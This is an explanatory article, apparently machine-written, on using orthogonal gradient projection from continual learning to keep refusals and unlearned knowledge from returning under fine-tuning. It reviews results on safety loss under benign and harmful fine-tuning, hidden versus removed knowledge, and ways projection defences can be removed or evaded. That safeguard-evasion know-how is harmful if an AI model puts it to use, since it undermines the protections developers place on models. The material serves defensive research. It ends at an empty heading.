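# Orthogonal gradient projection and the relearning of suppressed behaviours: what continual learning shows

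## Suppressed behaviours and how fine-tuning brings them back

In machine learning, a suppressed behaviour is something a neural network no longer does because its developers trained it to stop. A chatbot that once answered questions about building weapons and now refuses them has a suppressed behaviour. Unlearning, which is training or editing meant to remove particular knowledge or capabilities from a language model, also suppresses behaviours. Relearning is the return of such a behaviour through further training, whether intended or not. It can happen even when the new training data are unrelated to the behaviour.

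Continual learning is the study of how to train one network on a sequence of tasks without it forgetting the earlier ones. One of its techniques, orthogonal gradient projection, removes the part of each training step that would disturb what the network already does. Researchers developed it to protect skills, but it might also protect refusals, since refusing a request is also something a network already does.

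### Weights, gradients and forgetting

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights. Even a small language model today has a billion or more. Training starts by measuring the network's error on some examples, which is called the loss. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. An optimizer uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with new examples. Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to a network that has already been through its main training (pretraining), usually with far less data and a narrower aim.

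The loss covers only the current examples. Since a network uses the same weights for many purposes, a step that helps with new examples can damage old abilities, and the loss doesn't measure that damage. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They trained a language model with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. The forgetting vanished when they mixed in examples of the old tasks generated by a frozen copy of the model. So the network had room for all four tasks, but ordinary training did nothing to preserve the earlier ones.

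Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat safety training as the first task in a sequence and a customer's fine-tuning data as the second. They trained LLaMA2-7B, an openly available model, on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful prompts paired with refusals, and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems with no harmful content. The model then gave unsafe answers to 66% of harmful prompts. The rate was 46.4% when they fine-tuned on Python code instead, and 6.2% with film-review sentiment. Replay worked here, as it had for the toy model. Replaying 250 of the safety examples during the mathematics training, along with the safe model's original outputs on them, kept the rate to 0.5%.

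Relearning resembles catastrophic forgetting, except that the network loses the suppression instead of a skill that people wanted. To an observer, this loss looks like a gain because an old ability comes back. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, draw the same parallel for unlearning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the loss of alignment as "a structural property of fine-tuning itself", since harmless data can cause it. The film-review result suggests that this property is, at the least, very uneven.

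When the new data contain the suppressed behaviour, fine-tuning both makes the model forget the suppression and teaches it the behaviour directly. Alssum and colleagues also ran their tests with a tenth of the customer's data replaced by harmful examples, and the film-review figure rose from 6.2% to 78.3%. A defence then has to withstand a gradient that points directly towards the forbidden behaviour, which is harder than preventing accidental damage.

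### Hiding a behaviour and removing its basis

A suppressed behaviour can come back quickly only if some of what produces it remains in the weights. Suppression might destroy whatever produces the behaviour, or it might leave that in place and add something that blocks it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, reports the view that safety fine-tuning does the second, acting as a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain.

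Yang and colleagues looked for the wrapper in unlearned models. They estimated how strongly each neuron (here, one number in a layer's output) pushed the model towards or away from the answers that unlearning should have removed, both before and after unlearning. For most of the common methods they tried, the push away from those answers grew more than the push towards them shrank. They conclude that the methods mostly recruit new inhibiting neurons and leave the ones that carry the knowledge intact. The evidence is only suggestive, because each estimate is crude, just a neuron's value multiplied by a slope.

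An exact definition of removal comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training on it, and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the information if and only if

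I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Put plainly, the weights after unlearning would look no different, apart from the randomness of training, if the true answer had been the other one. If the model has stopped giving the answer but its weights still depend on it, the information is merely hidden.

Nobody can calculate that quantity for a large language model, so researchers need a practical test, and asking the model questions is a weak one. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes unlearned models in which further training recovered the lost knowledge, but methods that changed the weights little or not at all failed to recover it.

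### Two retraining experiments

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied small image classifiers, mainly ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. In the main experiment, they wanted to remove the influence of 500 pictures of aeroplanes, called the forget set. The rest of the training data was the retain set. Because the networks were small, the researchers could also train one from scratch on the retain set alone, which gave them a correct answer to compare against: the behaviour of a network never trained on the forget set.

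The experiment used the least typical aeroplanes because a network recognises an ordinary aeroplane whether or not that picture was in its training data, so forgetting the picture makes no visible difference. On the atypical pictures, the network trained from scratch scored about 50%. Several unlearning methods brought the original network down to roughly the same level, so they appeared to have worked.

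Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks for ten more passes on the retain set, which contained none of the 500 pictures. For several methods, accuracy on the forget set jumped from around 50% to nearly 100%. The same fine-tuning did not raise the accuracy of the network trained from scratch. This rules out the possibility that the remaining pictures were teaching the networks about strange aeroplanes, so the information must still have been in the unlearned weights. They found the same pattern with 500 atypical pictures drawn from all ten classes, with a larger network and with other image collections. The recovery was somewhat weaker when they fine-tuned on similar pictures that the network had never seen, so familiar data seem to restore more of the suppressed information.

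Methods that left the weights close to their original values were the most vulnerable. Methods that moved them further, for instance by adding random noise to all the weights and then repairing the damage, resisted much better but reduced accuracy on ordinary test pictures. These results are for memorised images in small classifiers, and language models may differ in the details. For example, rounding the weights to lower precision can revive unlearned knowledge in language models, but it did not do so in these classifiers.

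The knowledge that worries developers is also harder to define than a list of pictures. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates untraining, which removes the influence of particular examples, from removing a whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent. Siddiqui and colleagues studied untraining. A year earlier, Deeb and Roger had studied something closer to removing a whole concept or behaviour, in a language model far too expensive to retrain from scratch for comparison.

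In place of the missing comparison, they used facts that can't be inferred from one another. For example, knowing the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain doesn't help in guessing the year Pac-Man came out. They divided each collection of facts into five parts, usually at random, applied unlearning to all five, retrained the model on four of them (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth (157 facts). Because the facts are unrelated, any recovery on the fifth part has to come from the weights. They mainly used Llama 3 8B, and the test questions were multiple choice. They tried three unlearning methods: gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set; RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on hazardous text; and training on wrong answers.

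For facts learned in pretraining, retraining restored at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for dates of historical events, general academic questions and questions about hazardous topics. The ratio is not corrected for lucky guesses, so it would be well above zero even if the facts had been completely removed. But guessing does not explain why accuracy returned close to its original level in all three collections.

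The results differed for a fourth collection, made up of invented people with random years of birth, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35%. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after similar retraining, so those two methods seem to have removed nearly all of the birthday information. Recovery was still high after RMU. The first version of the paper had reported that the birthdays came back too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, some invented people were found to appear twice with different birthdays, and removing the duplicates reversed the result.

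Deeb and Roger checked whether the test could detect hidden birthdays. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to still be in the model. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. They tentatively explain the main birthday result by suggesting that fine-tuning makes rather superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. If so, experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them will make unlearning look more reliable than it is, though the evidence for this comes from a single collection of facts.

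### Directions of change

The simplest defence, preventing later training from reversing the weight change that suppressed a behaviour, may not be enough. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports experiments in which fine-tuning weakened the effect of a weight edit that had altered a model's behaviour, in some runs substantially. Yet fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, and never more than 2%, so the old behaviour returned through other changes to the weights. Deciding which changes to forbid therefore requires care and some geometry.

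A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow with a direction and a length. The gradient and the update (the change that one training step makes to the weights) are both vectors. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If it is zero, the vectors are orthogonal, meaning at right angles.

Consider a single unit with three weights, whose output is the dot product of those weights with a three-number input. Suppose its output on the input x = (1, 1, 0) has to stay as it is, and training on new data proposes the update d = (3, 1, 2). The output on x would then change by 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. Projection, in the sense used here, removes the part of the update that lies along x:

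d − (d·x / x·x) x = (3, 1, 2) − (4/2)(1, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 2).

The dot product of the new update with x is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the output on x does not change. The model can still learn on other inputs. On (0, 0, 1), for example, the output changes by 2, as it would have without the projection.

A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build by scaling a few vectors and adding them. Its dimension is the number of independent directions among those vectors, also called their rank. The inputs (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0) have rank 1 because they point the same way, so protecting one also protects the other. Adding (0, 0, 1) to the protected inputs raises the rank to 2 and leaves only multiples of (1, −1, 0) as permitted updates. A third independent direction would leave only the zero update. The directions in which updates are forbidden form the protected subspace, and those orthogonal to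 it form the free subspace.

If x represented a harmful prompt and the output represented a refusal, the projected update would not change the refusal. But real prompts vary far more than a single vector can capture, and a real model has many layers.

### Who runs the training

A constraint on updates works only if whoever runs the training applies it. In provider-run fine-tuning, customers send data to a company that keeps the weights on its own machines. Alssum and colleagues describe a setup in which the provider controls the safety training, the fine-tuning procedure and the hosting of the finished model, while the customer controls the contents of the data. The provider can therefore build a projection into every training step, and the customer cannot switch it off.

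Once a model's weights are released, anyone can train it with their own code, so a hostile user can simply delete the few lines that apply a projection. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) already described refusal and unlearning safeguards as trivial to remove with a few steps of fine-tuning. Much further training is innocent, but Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) warn that ordinary adaptation of an unlearned model can undo the unlearning by accident. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, note that open models often go through more fine-tuning after release. A well-meaning user might adopt a constraint voluntarily, but the developer cannot rely on this.

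The case for projection is therefore strongest where a provider controls the training. Even there, it depends on whether constraining the directions of weight updates can keep a behaviour suppressed, which is still unsettled.

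## How gradient projection protects what a network has learned

In a single unit, a projected update leaves the output on a protected input unchanged. A network with many layers is harder to protect because its output depends on products of weights from different layers. Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) treats all the weights as one vector and protects the directions to which the network's outputs are most sensitive. Orthogonal Weights Modification (OWM), Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) and Adam-NSCL work layer by layer, protecting the inputs that each layer received on old data.

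### Protecting outputs with OGD

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, start from a classifier that has finished one task and is about to learn another. For an input x and weights w, the classifier gives each class j a score fⱼ(x; w), called a logit. A small step −ηu, where η is the learning rate and u the direction, changes that score by

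fⱼ(x; w − ηu) − fⱼ(x; w) ≈ −η ∇fⱼ(x; w)·u.

If u is orthogonal to the gradient ∇fⱼ, the right-hand side is zero. OGD makes every later step orthogonal to a stored set of these gradients:

1. When a task ends, compute the gradient of the correct class's logit for a sample of its training examples. Farajtabar and colleagues kept 200 in their experiments.
2. Subtract from each gradient its components along those already stored. This procedure (Gram–Schmidt) leaves mutually orthogonal vectors v₁, v₂ and so on.
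3. On the next task, compute the ordinary loss gradient g and replace it with g̃ = g − Σ (g·vᵢ / vᵢ·vᵢ) vᵢ.
4. Take the step w ← w − ηg̃, and repeat from the top when the new task ends.

The network can still learn a new task after projection. The dot product of the new task's gradient g and the projected gradient g̃ equals the squared length of g̃, so a small enough step along −g̃ lowers that task's loss unless g̃ is zero.

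OGD stores gradients of the network's outputs, not of the loss. The loss gradient on an example is the output gradient multiplied by the error, so it almost vanishes once the network has learned the example well. A model that refuses a prompt with near certainty would have almost no loss gradient on that prompt, even if a small change to the weights could alter the refusal.

The formula above is approximate because OGD's guarantee is first-order. It holds for very small steps, where the network behaves as if it were linear in its weights. Consider a network with just two weights in a row, whose output on the input 1 is w₁w₂. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and its gradient is (1, 1), so OGD allows movement along (1, −1). A step of 0.1 in that direction gives 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and a step of 0.01 gives 0.9999, so making the step ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller. Singh, Dhaulakhandi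 and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, similarly prove that if an old task's loss gradient lies in the protected subspace, one projected step changes that loss only by an amount of order η².

Many small steps can still add up to a large error. When the two weights reach (1.5, 0.5), the output has fallen to 0.75 and its gradient is (0.5, 1.5), no longer the stored (1, 1). In the usual continual-learning setting the old data are gone, so OGD must keep using the old gradients and relies on the weights staying nearby. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates hurt the method, and used 0.001. A provider that kept its own safety examples could recompute the gradients, though this would take extra computation.

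### Why a layer's inputs are enough

The layer-by-layer methods need no output gradients. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, explain why with a short derivation. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to give the output o = Wx. Let δᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to the i-th output. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only through oᵢ, where it multiplies xⱼ, so the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is δᵢxⱼ. Collecting these for all the weights gives

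∇L = δxᵀ,

a matrix in which every row is a multiple of x. For the squared-error loss ½‖Wx − y‖², δ is simply the error Wx − y. Other losses, and layers deeper in a network, change how one calculates δ but not the form of the result. With a batch of examples the gradient is an average of such matrices, so each row is a combination of the batch's inputs. Plain gradient descent can therefore move a layer's weights only within the span of the inputs that the layer has received.

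This also shows when learning one thing disturbs another. A step on a new input changes the layer's output on an old input by −ηδ(x_new·x_old). If the two inputs are orthogonal, the old output does not change.

Take an old input (1, 0, 0), a new input (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a layer with two outputs. Suppose that on the new input the first output should rise by 1 and the second should fall by 2, so that δ = (−1, 2). With a learning rate of 1, the update −δxᵀ has the rows

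(0.6, 0, 0.8) and (−1.2, 0, −1.6).

On the new input this changes the outputs by 1 and −2, as intended. On the old input it also changes them, by 0.6 and −1.2. Removing the component along (1, 0, 0) from each row leaves

(0, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0, −1.6).

The outputs on the old input now change by 0. On the new input they change by 0.64 and −1.28, which is 64% of the correction. Repeating the step brings the total to 87% and then 95%, so the layer still learns the new example, but more slowly. If the new input had been (1, 0, 0) itself, with a different target, the projection would have removed the whole update. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, note that orthogonal projection works poorly or fails when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially.

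The same reasoning holds for convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights to every patch of an image. Each patch, flattened into a vector, counts as an input.

Protecting a layer's inputs is stricter than OGD. On an old input, the gradient of any network output with respect to W is also some vector times x_oldᵀ, so an update that gives zero on x_old is orthogonal to that gradient. The reverse does not hold, because for each stored example OGD forbids only one direction among all the network's weights, while the layer-by-layer rule forbids one direction in every row of every weight matrix.

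### OWM, GPM and Adam-NSCL

OWM is the oldest of the four methods. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, collect a layer's old inputs as the columns of a matrix A and define the projector

P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and α is a small constant that keeps the inverse computable. Multiplying each row of an update by P removes nearly all of its component in the span of the old inputs. For the old input (1, 0, 0) and α = 0.01, about 1% of that component survives.

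Storing every old input would take too much memory, so OWM updates P as it goes. Starting from P = I, each batch with mean input x̄ changes it to

P − (Px̄)(Px̄)ᵀ / (α + x̄ᵀPx̄),

which matches the published rule apart from a constant scale. Each update removes whatever part of x̄ the earlier batches had not already covered. Because the rule uses batch averages, it protects the average input of each batch and not every input in it. *Adaptive Orthogonal Projection for Continual Learning* (2022) reports an issue in OWM's mathematical derivation and a corrected method that is significantly more accurate.

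GPM calculates its subspace once, at the end of each task. Saha and colleagues pass a random sample of the task's training examples through the network and record the activations entering each layer as the columns of a matrix R. They then apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds orthogonal directions and ranks them by how much of the columns' total squared length each accounts for. GPM keeps the top directions, as many as it takes to reach a chosen share of that total, such as 95% or 99%. These become the columns of a matrix M, and on later tasks each layer's gradient G becomes

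G − GMMᵀ.

After the next task, GPM subtracts from the new activations the part that M already covers. It then applies SVD to the remainder and adds the strongest directions to M, so the protected subspace can only grow.

Adam-NSCL approaches the subspace from the other side and looks for directions that the old inputs barely use. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, keep one matrix per layer, C = (1/n) Σ xxᵀ, averaged over all n old inputs. Its size depends on the width of the layer and not on the number of examples. For any direction u,

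uᵀCu = (1/n) Σ (u·x)².

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so the directions with Cu = 0 are exactly those orthogonal to every old input. They form the null space of C, which is the free subspace. Real data seldom leave any direction completely unused, so Adam-NSCL uses the directions with the smallest singular values as an approximation. It projects the update after the optimizer Adam has rescaled it, because rescaling a projected gradient could turn it back towards protected directions.

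*The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) applies the four methods to linear regression, where the gradient of the output is the input. Although their formulas differ, all four then use the same kind of update, an ordinary gradient multiplied by a projector onto the free subspace. OGD converges to the best solution for the new task among those that solve the old tasks, and the other three do so approximately.

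A later variant does not use old inputs. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies SVD to the network's current weights and trains only in the directions where those weights are weakest. This saves memory but assumes that weak directions in the weights hold little of what the network has learned.

### When the guarantee is exact

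If every layer's update maps its stored activations to exactly zero, the network's outputs on the stored inputs do not change, however large the step. Wang and colleagues prove this by induction, first over layers and then over training steps.

Let h¹ = x be an old input, and let each layer l compute oˡ = Wˡhˡ and pass on hˡ⁺¹ = σ(oˡ), where σ is a fixed function. Assume that every update satisfies ΔWˡhˡ = 0 for the activation hˡ stored when the old task ended. The first layer receives x, which training does not alter, so

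(W¹ + ΔW¹)h¹ = W¹h¹,

and the second layer receives the same h² as before. Now suppose that layer l receives the same hˡ as before. Then (Wˡ + ΔWˡ)hˡ = Wˡhˡ, and layer l + 1 also receives the same activation as before. This carries through to the final output. Since every stored activation is still correct after the step, the argument applies again to the next step, and to any number of steps.

The proof uses no slopes or approximations, so it holds for any step size. In the network with output w₁w₂, both layers receive the activation 1, so the rule freezes both weights. This blocks updates along (1, −1), which OGD allowed, and so avoids OGD's error, but it also prevents all further learning. A realistic layer has many more input directions, and some remain free for new learning.

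Saha and colleagues argue on similar grounds that GPM does not need OGD's small learning rates. Singh and colleagues claim only that GPM is safe to first order. The exact result does not apply to GPM in practice, because GPM leaves the weaker directions unprotected. If a stored activation has a component r outside the protected subspace, a weight change ΔW changes the layer's output on it by ΔWr. That change is proportional to how far the weights move, and it also alters the input to the next layer. Adam-NSCL has the same weakness. In a ResNet-18 image classifier, Wang and colleagues found that the directions they treated as free carried a small but nonzero share of the total in C, less than 5% at every layer.

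Even the exact result covers only the stored inputs. In the first layer it extends to any combination of them, but σ can turn such a combination into an activation that the second layer does not protect. A reworded version of a protected prompt is therefore not guaranteed protection, although it may benefit if its activations lie close to the protected subspace.

The proof also assumes that only the weight matrices change. Many layers add a trainable vector called a bias to their output, and constraining W does not stop the bias from changing. GPM's experiments used no biases. Other options are to freeze the biases or to treat them as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. The extra input makes all inputs more alike, and in the worked example it raises the dot product of the two inputs from 0.6 to 1.6.

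Normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard range, cause a similar problem. Batch normalisation uses averages over many examples, then applies a trainable scale and shift, and a change to any of these changes the layer's output. Saha and colleagues learned the normalisation parameters on the first task and reused them for all the others. Wang and colleagues only penalised changes to them, so their theorem does not cover their full network. Language models mostly normalise each activation vector separately, so the operation stays the same as long as the trainable scale and shift are frozen.

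The proof also applies to attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different parts of a text. The model multiplies the activation of each token (a word or piece of a word) by three weight matrices to produce queries, keys and values, then applies a fixed function to them. If the updates to all three matrices give zero when multiplied by every token's stored activation, the queries, keys and values stay the same, and so does the output of attention. A long prompt therefore contributes many vectors to the protected subspace, one for each token.

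The projection rule has to change when training adjusts something other than a matrix that multiplies stored activations. *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning* (2024) trains extra input vectors, which interact with the old ones through attention and normalisation. Its method needs two projectors and an additional loss term. *Mamba-CL* (2024) deals with state-space models, an alternative to attention. It derives separate projectors for four groups of parameters from three sets of stored features.

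### Results from 2018 to 2021

The original experiments are old, and all of them used image classifiers that were small by today's standards, but they show how the methods behaved in the conditions their inventors designed them for.

Zeng and colleagues used OWM to teach a classifier the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, one category at a time. It reached 75.2% accuracy, against 78.3% when the classifier learned all the categories together and 4.3% when it learned them in sequence without protection. On 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, OWM reached 93.5%, against 97.5% for joint training. But OWM trained only one layer of weights, on top of a larger network already trained to extract image features, so changes in one layer could not disrupt another.

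Farajtabar and colleagues trained the whole of a tiny network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In Split MNIST, each of five tasks covers two of the digits, and OGD finished with at least 98% accuracy on every task. Permuted MNIST, which shuffles the pixels differently for each task, was harder. After five tasks, OGD's accuracy on the first was 79.5%, compared with 60.6% for unprotected training and 93.2% for joint training. A rival method, A-GEM, did better than OGD, with 85.5%. A-GEM keeps old examples and corrects a step only when it would raise the average loss on them, so it permits changes that improve the old tasks, which strict projection rules out.

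Saha and colleagues (first three rows of the table) and Wang and colleagues (last two rows) then tested longer sequences. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of the sequence, with backward transfer in brackets, both in percentage points. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on each earlier task since the network finished learning it, so a negative value means forgetting. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) is an older method that penalises changes to weights important for earlier tasks.

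| Task sequence | GPM or Adam-NSCL | OWM | OGD | EWC | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | GPM: 93.9 (−3) | 90.7 (−1) | 82.6 (−14) | 90.0 (−4) | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | GPM: 72.5 (0) | 50.9 (−30) | not run | 68.8 (−2) | 79.6 |
| miniImageNet, 20 tasks | GPM: 60.4 (0) | not run | not run | 52.0 (−12) | 69.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Adam-NSCL: 73.8 (−1.6) | 68.9 (−1.9) | not run | 70.8 (−2.8) | not run |
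| TinyImageNet, 25 tasks | Adam-NSCL: 58.3 (−6.1) | 50.0 (−3.6) | not run | 52.3 (−6.2) | not run |

GPM's lack of forgetting on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet is the most impressive result here. Its accuracy was still 7 to 9 points below joint training, so the gap came from learning the later tasks less well. On Permuted MNIST, GPM used about 400 times less memory than OGD and trained in 245 seconds instead of 1,658.

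Saha and colleagues found 30 points of forgetting with OWM on CIFAR-100, while Wang and colleagues found less than 2. Saha's group used a five-layer AlexNet and Wang's used a ResNet-18, but the difference could also come from how each group implemented the method. A single benchmark figure is therefore weak evidence about a projection method itself.

On all the sequences except Permuted MNIST, each task also had its own output layer, and the experimenters told the network which task each test image came from. This setup removes a large source of interference between tasks. A chatbot uses one output layer for all requests, and nobody tells it whether the next request belongs to its safety training or to the customer's task.

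### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, reimplemented 19 continual-learning methods in one software library. GPM scored 74.4% on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, slightly above the originally reported figure. TRGP, a successor that loosens the constraint between related tasks, scored 78.2%.

GPM did much worse in a harder test, where the network trained on each example only once and wasn't given the task each test image came from. Its final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 13.4%, while the best method, RanPAC, reached 88.1%, but RanPAC starts from a large pretrained network and GPM started from random weights. Among the 11 methods that started from scratch, GPM came fourth, behind three that replayed stored images. InfLoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen pretrained network and keeps each task's matrices nearly orthogonal to the earlier ones,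 reached 83.0%. The gap therefore seems to come far more from pretraining than from any weakness of projection, and Li and colleagues also attribute it to pretraining. That is mildly encouraging for safety, since fine-tuning a language model always starts from a pretrained network.

Li and colleagues also used a sequence of five very different image collections, with repeated training but again without naming the task. GPM ranked eleventh of the 20 methods listed, with 69.9% against 87.9% for the best. When they mixed the categories of all five collections at random across the tasks, GPM's score fell to 62.5% but its rank rose to ninth, ahead of several methods that used pretrained networks.

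Newer projection methods outperform the originals. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) improved on Adam-NSCL by 0.7 to 2.2 points, and *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance with Self-Supervision* (2025) extends the approach to tests that don't name the task. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *FOGO*, report that one version of their optimizer beats GPM under GPM's own test conditions with similar memory. Like GPM, that version subtracts each update's component in a protected subspace, but it builds the subspace from past weight updates instead of activations.

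OGD has fared worst. Singh and colleagues retested it on Split MNIST against synaptic intelligence, which penalises changes to important weights. Averaged over the five tasks, synaptic intelligence scored 97%, unprotected training 76% and OGD only 68%, far below its original result. Unlike the original experiment, the retest used two passes over the data instead of five and added momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Singh and colleagues also appear to have stored gradients of the loss, which Farajtabar and colleagues had warned against. OGD kept the first task at 99.9% but reached only 42.7% on the last. A provider protecting a refusal would care most about retaining the first task, but its customers would want the model to learn later tasks well.

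## Using projection to keep a behaviour suppressed

A provider that fine-tunes a model on customers' data could use projection in three ways to guard against relearning. It could protect the model's refusals as an old task. It could block changes along a direction that seems to carry the behaviour. Or it could build the suppression so that ordinary training never alters it.

### Protecting the suppressed outputs

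Let F be a set of prompts that the model now refuses, or about which unlearning has left it ignorant, and let θ* be its weights at that point. These outputs become the old task, and the customer's data become the new one. In the style of OGD, every later update Δθ has to satisfy

∇fⱼ(x; θ*)·Δθ = 0 for every x in F and every output j.

In the layer-by-layer style, the condition is

ΔWˡhˡ(x) = 0 for every x in F and every layer l.

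Protecting every output matters more for a chatbot than for an image classifier. For a classifier, full protection takes one gradient per example and class, though Farajtabar and colleagues got slightly better results from the correct class alone. A language model has a separate score for each of the many thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. If the provider protected only the score of the token that opens a refusal, fine-tuning could still raise the score of "Sure" above it. The layer-by-layer condition prevents this because it fixes all the scores on a stored prompt at once. Some published safety defences take this general form.

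### Blocking a direction

Suppose that a layer's output differs along some unit vector r between requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. To stop training from changing what the layer's weights produce along r, the provider can require

rᵀΔW = 0,

which it achieves by replacing each update ΔW with (I − rrᵀ)ΔW. In a layer with two outputs and r = (1, 0), this deletes the first row of the update and leaves the second alone.

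The condition is attractive because it covers every input, including prompts that nobody stored. For any activation h entering the layer, rᵀ(W + ΔW)h equals rᵀWh. But training can still change h by altering earlier layers, and it can change how later layers respond to the component of this layer's output along r.

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction drifts when developers train a model to follow instructions, and treats this drift as a main cause of lost safety. It uses a projection constraint to hold the direction steady. But a direction can persist while the behaviour weakens. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data, as a provider would do for a customer. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, yet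 the models' activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. That separation reflects whether a request is harmful rather than whether the model will refuse it, so holding the refusal direction steady might work better.

A cruder version picks one direction v in weight space, such as the change that safety training made, and requires v·Δθ = 0. This rule would have done little to preserve the edit in the weight-editing experiments described earlier, because fine-tuning weakened the edit's effect almost entirely through changes in other directions.

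### Placing the suppression out of reach

The provider can also leave later training alone and constrain the suppressing edit. Let S be the change that the edit makes to a layer's weights. Let B be a matrix whose columns span the activations that the layer receives on the data people will later use for fine-tuning. The requirement is

SB = 0.

Saha and colleagues' result on gradients and inputs implies that every row of a later update from benign training lies in the span of B. Every row of S is orthogonal to that span, so benign training neither strengthens nor erodes the edit. The design needs no enforcement afterwards, so it could even protect released weights from well-meaning users. It does little against a hostile user who trains on harmful prompts, because the edit must act on those prompts' activations to suppress anything, and the gradients from those prompts can therefore change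 it.

Unlearning methods already use related ideas. *FG-OrIU* (Feng, Tu and colleagues, 2026) removes classes one after another from pretrained image models. It steers updates towards the directions that the unwanted classes use and away from those that the remaining classes use. *UNO* (2025) adds a term to the unlearning loss that pushes the forget-set and retain-set gradients towards orthogonality. The two gradients also became more orthogonal under a rival method without that term, and unlearning worked before they were fully orthogonal.

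A result in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) limits how much can stay out of reach. Take an unlearned network and a reference network whose internal features differ by d(x) on input x, but whose outputs agree because the final layer ignores the difference. After one gradient step on a fine-tuning input z, the final layer responds to the difference in proportion to

φ(z)·d(x),

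where φ(z) is the unlearned network's feature vector for z. The difference stays harmless only if it is orthogonal to the features of the fine-tuning data. Once those features span the whole space, no difference can stay hidden. A customer with a large and varied dataset may come close to this without any bad intent.

### Preserving is easier than blocking

Continual learning has a different goal from blocking relearning, even though protecting the suppressed outputs looks like the most direct way to apply its methods. Continual learning researchers want the outputs on stored inputs to stay fixed and everything else to remain learnable. A provider that wants to block relearning needs one kind of behaviour to be unlearnable on inputs that nobody stored, such as rewordings, translations and new questions on the same subject.

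Projection treats any input that was not stored as new material. The proof that a projected step still lowers the new task's loss is reassuring when that task is sorting photographs, but it also holds when the task is answering questions about weapons.

In *Debugging using Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Chilkuri and Eliasmith (2022) deliberately used the fact that OGD leaves a network free to change behaviour whose gradients have not been stored. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with the labels of 2 and 3 swapped, then stored OGD gradients for a few hundred images of the other eight digits. When they moved the weights in random directions orthogonal to those gradients, the network's answers on 2s and 3s became no better than guesses, while its performance on the other digits mostly held up. In a second experiment, they started again from the network trained on swapped labels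 and used projected training to teach it the right ones. It reached 98% accuracy, as good as training from scratch on clean data.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes strong from weak resistance. A model has strong resistance if no amount of harmful training pushes it past a chosen threshold of harmfulness, and weak resistance if it passes the threshold only after many training steps. Its criteria for a defence also include generalisation to harmful examples the defender never had and continued trainability on harmless data. Projection does well on trainability, and it gives stored prompts strong resistance where its guarantee is exact. For a prompt that resembles a stored one, a small calculation shows how much resistance remains.

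### Relearning through a paraphrase

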